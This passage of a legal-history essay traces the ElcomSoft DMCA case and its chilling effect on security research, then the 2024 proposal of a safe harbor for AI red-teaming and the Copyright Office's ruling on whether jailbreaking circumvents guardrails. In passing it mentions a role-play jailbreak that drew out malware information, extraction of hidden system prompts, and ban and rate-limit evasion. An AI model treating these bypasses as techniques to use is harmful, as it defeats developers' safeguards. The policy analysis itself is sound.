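The trial lasted two weeks. Both sides agreed that ElcomSoft had sold software designed to break copyright protection, so the case depended on what the company had believed, as Bowman (2002) reported for CNET in *ElcomSoft verdict*. The prosecutor, Scott Frewing, told jurors that ElcomSoft was "selling a burglar tool" for profit and had known it was breaking the law. The defense replied that ElcomSoft had withdrawn the program within days of learning of Adobe's concerns. Sklyarov and Alexander Katalov testified that they had not thought the program illegal, although Sklyarov admitted that people could use it for bad purposes, according to the television station KMAX. An Adobe engineer conceded that the two firms Adobe had hired to search the web for unauthorized e-books had found none.

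Ignorance of the law is not normally a defense. The law professor Orin Kerr (2002) explained in *GWU prof Orin Kerr explains why Elcomsoft acquittal happened* that Congress makes an exception when it limits a crime to "willful" violations, as it does in tax law, because the rules are hard to understand. Whyte told the jurors they could convict only if ElcomSoft's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to violate the law.

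On December 17, 2002, the jury acquitted ElcomSoft on every count. According to Out-Law News, jurors thought the program violated the DMCA but that the company had not knowingly broken the law. The foreman, Dennis Strader, said the jurors had found the law confusing, which made it easier to believe that Russian executives had misunderstood it. Fair use seems to have influenced them too. Strader said that e-book buyers had "no rights at all" under the format and that the jury had struggled with that idea.

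In EFF's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case* (2002), the lawyer Fred von Lohmann said the verdict sent a strong message to prosecutors who wanted to jail toolmakers. Princeton CITP's *ElcomSoft Acquitted* (2002) warned against reading much into the verdict, since it depended on the narrow question of what the company had known. The warning is more convincing, because a jury verdict does not bind later courts, and one prosecutor took comfort that Whyte had upheld both the law and American jurisdiction. The publicity also made it harder for the next seller to plead ignorance, a defense that would not have defeated a civil suit like the one Felten feared.

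### The product and the talk

Prosecutors had good grounds to treat the case as one about commerce. ElcomSoft advertised the program as a way to remove restrictions, charged for it, and did not ask customers for a research purpose. Publishers took the same view. Pat Schroeder, president of the Association of American Publishers, compared the program to handing out keys to a bookstore. Even a sympathetic columnist in Information Today saw that selling the program undermined the defense that Sklyarov was merely exposing weak encryption. EFF, which was assisting the defense, accepted that the FBI had not arrested Sklyarov because of his speech.

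The talk nevertheless brought Sklyarov to the United States, where he could be arrested. Adobe told O'Connell about it, and O'Connell's affidavit quoted the conference website's description of it at length. Prosecutors also mentioned it in their announcement of the arrest, *Russian Man Charged in California under Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. If Sklyarov had stayed in Moscow, he would probably have remained free. Foreign researchers could reasonably conclude that presenting their work in the United States might expose them to arrest for something they or their employers had done at home.

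Critics also objected to the law itself. Jennifer Granick of Stanford Law School said that companies could use technology to take away fair use while programmers could not use technology to restore it. The Cambridge cryptographer Ross Anderson wrote to the U.S. Attorney about widespread alarm among academics abroad, according to EFF's *U.S. v. ElcomSoft & Sklyarov Archive*.

As a precedent, the case has little bearing on scientists who only publish findings. It is more relevant to researchers who release or sell working tools, or whose employers do. ElcomSoft made the commercial decisions, but the FBI jailed its employee Sklyarov, and Adobe, which had made the complaint, could not get him released.

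### Work that researchers withheld

Some researchers changed their plans after the events of 2001. In August, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting video on its way to a screen. No company had threatened him, but he refused to publish the details because he often visited the United States and feared a lawsuit or prosecution there. The weakness became public anyway in November, when another group of cryptographers presented an attack on HDCP. Information Today reported a similar case that month, in which an anonymous programmer claimed to have decrypted Microsoft's e-book format but did not release the software.

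Alan Cox, a leading British developer of Linux, resigned in July 2001 from the committee of a Linux conference run by USENIX, the association that later hosted Felten's talk. Cox argued that Sklyarov's arrest had made the United States unsafe for foreign programmers. His resignation was a protest and a decision about travel, and did not involve withholding a research finding.

The delay in 2005 did clearer harm. J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student working with Felten at Princeton, discovered that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs created security holes in customers' computers. He delayed publication for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA, and customers kept playing the discs without knowing the risk. Another researcher, Mark Russinovich, then revealed on October 31 that the software hid itself on people's machines.

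EFF collected all three episodes during its long campaign against the DMCA. The episodes show that capable researchers took the legal risk seriously, but EFF was looking for examples of harm, and nobody knows how many researchers in the same position went ahead. The main evidence for why these researchers held back is also their own explanations.

### Attempts to measure the effect

In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), University of California, San Diego computer scientists Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues noted that the well-known legal actions against researchers are "inherently anecdotal in nature". They set out to measure the pressure of legal risk instead. A count of lawsuits misses abandoned projects, and a survey relies on what researchers remember and choose to report. People who left the field are the hardest to survey.

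Interviews can show how legal fear affects decisions, but not how common that fear is. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes interviews in which researchers discussed going through intermediaries or withholding public disclosure altogether. Some wanted to reduce legal risk, but others wanted to protect third parties or their own reputations, so not every unpublished flaw is evidence of a chilling effect.

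In 2026, Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas published a study at the USENIX Security conference on researchers' experiences of legal risk. *Above the Parapets*, a post on the disclose.io blog, welcomed the study as evidence that anti-hacking law deters good-faith research. Disclose.io, which the study recommends as part of the solution, promotes legal protections for researchers. A Lawfare article based on interviews also describes non-legal pressure, including political pressure that led a university to close whole research programs and lay off staff. When researchers face several such pressures at once, it is hard to tell how much of their caution is due to the DMCA.

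## From protecting security research to protecting AI evaluation, 2003–2026

Security researchers won legal protection in small steps after 2001. The triennial rulemakings of 2000 and 2003 produced no exemption for their work. In 2006, after the Sony BMG episode, the Librarian of Congress let people break the protection on music CDs to find and fix security flaws that the protection had caused. In 2010 the Librarian allowed similar tests on video games. A general exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015, but it covered only certain devices, such as consumer products, cars and medical implants. The Librarian removed that limit in 2018 and in 2021 dropped the condition that the research must not break any other law.

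Under one of the remaining conditions, researchers must either test a device they have lawfully acquired or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. This matters a great deal for AI because researchers can easily comply by buying a router and examining its software, but they need permission to test a chatbot on its developer's servers.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the CFAA, the anti-hacking law, over good-faith security research. Private companies can still sue under the same law, and the department can change its policy without going to Congress. Like the copyright exemption, the policy protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Many AI evaluators are testing for something else, such as whether a model shows racial bias or will produce abusive images.

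### The safe harbor proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to close this gap voluntarily. Its 23 authors, many of whom had tested generative AI systems, reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of the testing that exposes flaws, including jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to produce what its developer wants it to refuse). Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. The authors found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney but not at the other four.

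Several developers already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could withhold protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, although the paper still described the scope as unclear. The review dates from March 2024 and covered systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it does not show what developers promise in late 2026.

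"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so the number of suspensions and the reasons for them are unclear. The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. In its terms, the company warned users who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

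Longpre and colleagues made little use of the 2001 cases and named neither Felten nor Sklyarov. In one sentence, they wrote that computer security had seen "contentious legal threats and lawsuits against academics" and credited such conflicts with producing the Justice Department's 2022 policy. Their citations for the threats and lawsuits include a 2001 story in The Register, a technology news site, about the SDMI crack, and a public list of legal threats against researchers. Felten's case is only loosely connected to the 2022 policy, because Oppenheim's letter relied on the DMCA and a contract, whereas the policy came 21 years later and concerns the CFAA. They drew more on social media research, for which other scholars had already proposed a safe harbor.

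Their proposed legal safe harbor is a developer's public promise not to threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research follows its disclosure policy. The developer would give up claims under Section 1201, treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research had been in good faith. Researchers could investigate behavior that the usage policy prohibits, but they would have to:

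- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems or destroying data;
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report the problem and delete their copies.

The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Its promise could not prevent a criminal prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even for a test.

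"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also proposes a technical safe harbor, because a promise not to sue does not stop a company from closing an account. Developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeals process and reinstate wrongly suspended researchers. Universities, nonprofits or a government research program could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

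The preprint's abstract referred to "indemnifying" safety research, which would normally mean covering a researcher's losses. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues' *Position* (2024), the version published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, dropped the word from its abstract. The omission better matches the proposal, in which companies promise not to sue but do not offer to pay anyone's legal costs.

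### The risk of misuse

Developers have a serious reason to forbid jailbreaking. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon works for both a researcher and someone who wants to build one, and the developer may be unable to tell them apart.

Longpre and colleagues replied that their safe harbor would protect people based on their conduct, not on whether they call themselves researchers. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection, so malicious users would face the same legal deterrent as before. This answers the worry about lawsuits well, because a court can afterward examine what someone did.

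It is a weaker answer to the worry about account suspensions. Developers suspend users partly to stop them before they cause harm, and a later review cannot take back instructions that a model has already given. Advance approval by a university would reduce this risk but would also create new gatekeepers. The paper acknowledged that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude their critics.

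### The petition to exempt AI research

Supporters of AI evaluation also sought help from the Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption, which the Office labeled Class 4, that would let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report flaws, supported the request, as did the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and a group of academics that included several of the safe harbor paper's authors. They asked the Office to cover research into "trustworthiness" more broadly, including discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

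The three opponents were ACT, an association of app makers; the two bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which filed jointly; and Joint Creators, a coalition of copyright owners' groups. None was an AI developer. They argued that the exemption was too broad, and the disc licensors feared it would cover any player with AI built into it. They also said that the petitioners had not identified a lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the terms of service.

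The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, largely accepted this last point. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research valuable and probably noninfringing but recommended against the exemption because Section 1201 did not appear to prohibit what the researchers wanted to do. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reports that the Librarian adopted all her recommendations.

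Perlmutter examined three kinds of barrier on hosted AI systems. She accepted that a login system is a classic access control and that hacking into one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers had described opening new accounts after a ban or borrowing a colleague's account. Most district courts that had considered the question had held that using valid credentials does not circumvent a login system, even if the user lacks permission to use them.

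Rate limits cap the number of requests a user can send in a given period. Perlmutter reasoned that they do not meet the statute's definition of an access control, because they require users to limit their requests but not to supply anything to gain access. She noted that researchers could stay within the limits by spacing out their requests, a technique taught in OpenAI's own documentation. Researchers had also mentioned switching between internet addresses. On the thin evidence before her, she doubted that this was circumvention either, and cited a case in which a company had blocked traffic from some internet providers but left its site open through others.

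The remaining barriers are guardrails. Developers build them by filtering prompts and answers, adding hidden instructions to each prompt, or training the model to refuse harmful requests. Perlmutter concluded that guardrails do not control access, because a "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass through them. She also thought that researchers did not circumvent guardrails by jailbreaking. In one study, a chatbot refused to answer a question about malware but answered when the researchers placed the question inside a role-playing conversation. Because the system had processed this prompt like any other, the researchers had not disabled or bypassed the guardrail as a technical measure, although they had defeated its purpose.

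The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which advises the Register, agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. Developers often train models not to reveal their hidden instructions. The agency argued that someone who extracts these instructions with a jailbreak gains access to protected material and therefore circumvents an access control. This example is stronger than the role-playing one because the tester seeks text that the developer wrote and tried to keep secret. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreaking as the petitioners described it was unlikely to qualify as circumvention.

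### The evidence of a chilling effect on AI research

The petitioners also had trouble showing that fear of Section 1201 had stopped anyone. They cited a study whose researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiments, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. Perlmutter accepted that this had limited the research, but the researchers had not said they were worried about copyright law. Southen had opened two more accounts and finished the project before Midjourney banned those too. Other researchers had tested systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without reporting any trouble.

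The petitioners relied on the safe harbor paper for evidence of a chilling effect, and the paper cited Weiss's petition as evidence that the legal risk was real. Perlmutter pointed out that a petition cannot prove the harm it alleges. She wanted "an objective basis for fearing section 1201 liability", though she did not require proof of an actual threat. Judge Brown had used almost the same test when he dismissed Felten's lawsuit. Like Brown, Perlmutter suggested that the researchers' problem might be one for Congress.

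She also warned that an unnecessary exemption could imply that researchers outside it were breaking the law. This is a reasonable concern, and her analysis probably gives evaluators a better argument than a narrow exemption would have. But she based her view of what Section 1201 "likely" covers on a limited record, and a judge in a private lawsuit could disagree.

### Two rulings on the same barrier

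In 2026 two federal courts considered whether a system that blocks automated visitors is an access control. SerpApi sells a service that automatically collects Google search results. Google sued the company in December 2025, claiming that it had circumvented a barrier called SearchGuard and trafficked in a service for doing so (PPC Land, *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on July 20, 2026.

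Gonzalez Rogers held that SearchGuard does not "effectively control access" under the DMCA when the search results behind it contain no copyrighted content, and she permanently dismissed that part of the case. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* reported that Google could revive its claims about results that do contain copyrighted material, such as licensed images, if it alleged that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect their works. The judge gave Google 21 days to do so, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026).

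Another district court then allowed a similar claim to proceed. Reddit had sued SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity for getting around SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to posts that any human visitor could read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens for residents but not for other visitors. It distinguished Google's case because Reddit had given specifics about its licensing agreement with Google. Both rulings came at an early stage, and neither court decided whether SerpApi had broken the law.

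The Google ruling offers AI evaluators some help, because a developer suing under Section 1201 would have to identify a copyrighted work that the tester had accessed. Perlmutter observed that it was unsettled whether AI models are copyrightable, and that people who use a hosted system may never access the model itself. The ruling's point about authorization would help evaluators less, because a developer doesn't need anyone else's permission to protect software it owns.

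The Reddit ruling should worry evaluators who automate their work. Sending thousands of prompts through rotating IP addresses, or disguising a program as a human user, resembles what Reddit accused SerpApi of doing. Typing a jailbreak into an ordinary account carries much less legal risk.

### The 2027 rulemaking

Perlmutter had invited AI researchers to return in the next rulemaking with better evidence. On October 28, 2026, the Copyright Office proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider afresh. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the contested renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027.

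The security research exemption is therefore on course for renewal. It is less clear whether any of the ten classes would help AI evaluators. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, by the investment writer Gayed (2026), mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but does not list all ten. Gayed also quotes the Office as confirming that an existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit universities break locks to compile training data for AI models. That exemption helps people who build models for research, but not those who test a company's finished product.

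### How closely AI evaluation resembles the 2001 cases

Evaluators who prompt a hosted model probably do not circumvent anything, so the CFAA is a more plausible threat to them than copyright law. Longpre and colleagues warned that developers could use it to sue people who access models in unintended ways, although they acknowledged that the law on such attacks is complicated. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorized access merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. This should help an evaluator who has a valid account, but it helps less after a ban, because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission.

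Contract terms provide the closest parallel with Felten. SDMI and AI developers both set conditions through online agreements and reserved the right to object later. But SDMI had invited the attacks and had not expressly forbidden Felten's team to publish, whereas many AI developers' terms prohibited the testing itself. An evaluator who breaks such terms has a weaker contractual position than Felten's team had.

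The most immediate danger for AI evaluators is losing their accounts. The music industry needed a lawyer's letter to stop Felten's paper, because the team already had the music clips and its results. An AI developer can end the research by closing an account before there is anything to publish, without making a legal claim that anyone could challenge. Felten's team faced a lesser form of this dependence when SDMI's faulty online test prevented it from confirming its attack on Technology D. A waiver of DMCA claims would not protect evaluators' access, so the technical safe harbor may matter more to most of them than the legal one.

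Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models they can download and run themselves. Longpre and colleagues reported that much independent research had concentrated on Meta's Llama models for this reason. However, a flaw in a downloadable model may not exist in the hosted systems most people use, so this solution leaves some of the most important products less thoroughly examined.

Sklyarov's case, which concerned a commercial product for unlocking copyrighted books, is a poor match for most AI evaluation. Perlmutter did not mention it when discussing the AI petition, and her reasoning suggests that even someone who sold a collection of jailbreak prompts would not ordinarily be trafficking in circumvention tools. The case would be relevant if someone sold software for breaking into an AI company's login system or decrypting a protected model, and no exemption from the Librarian could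 protect that seller.
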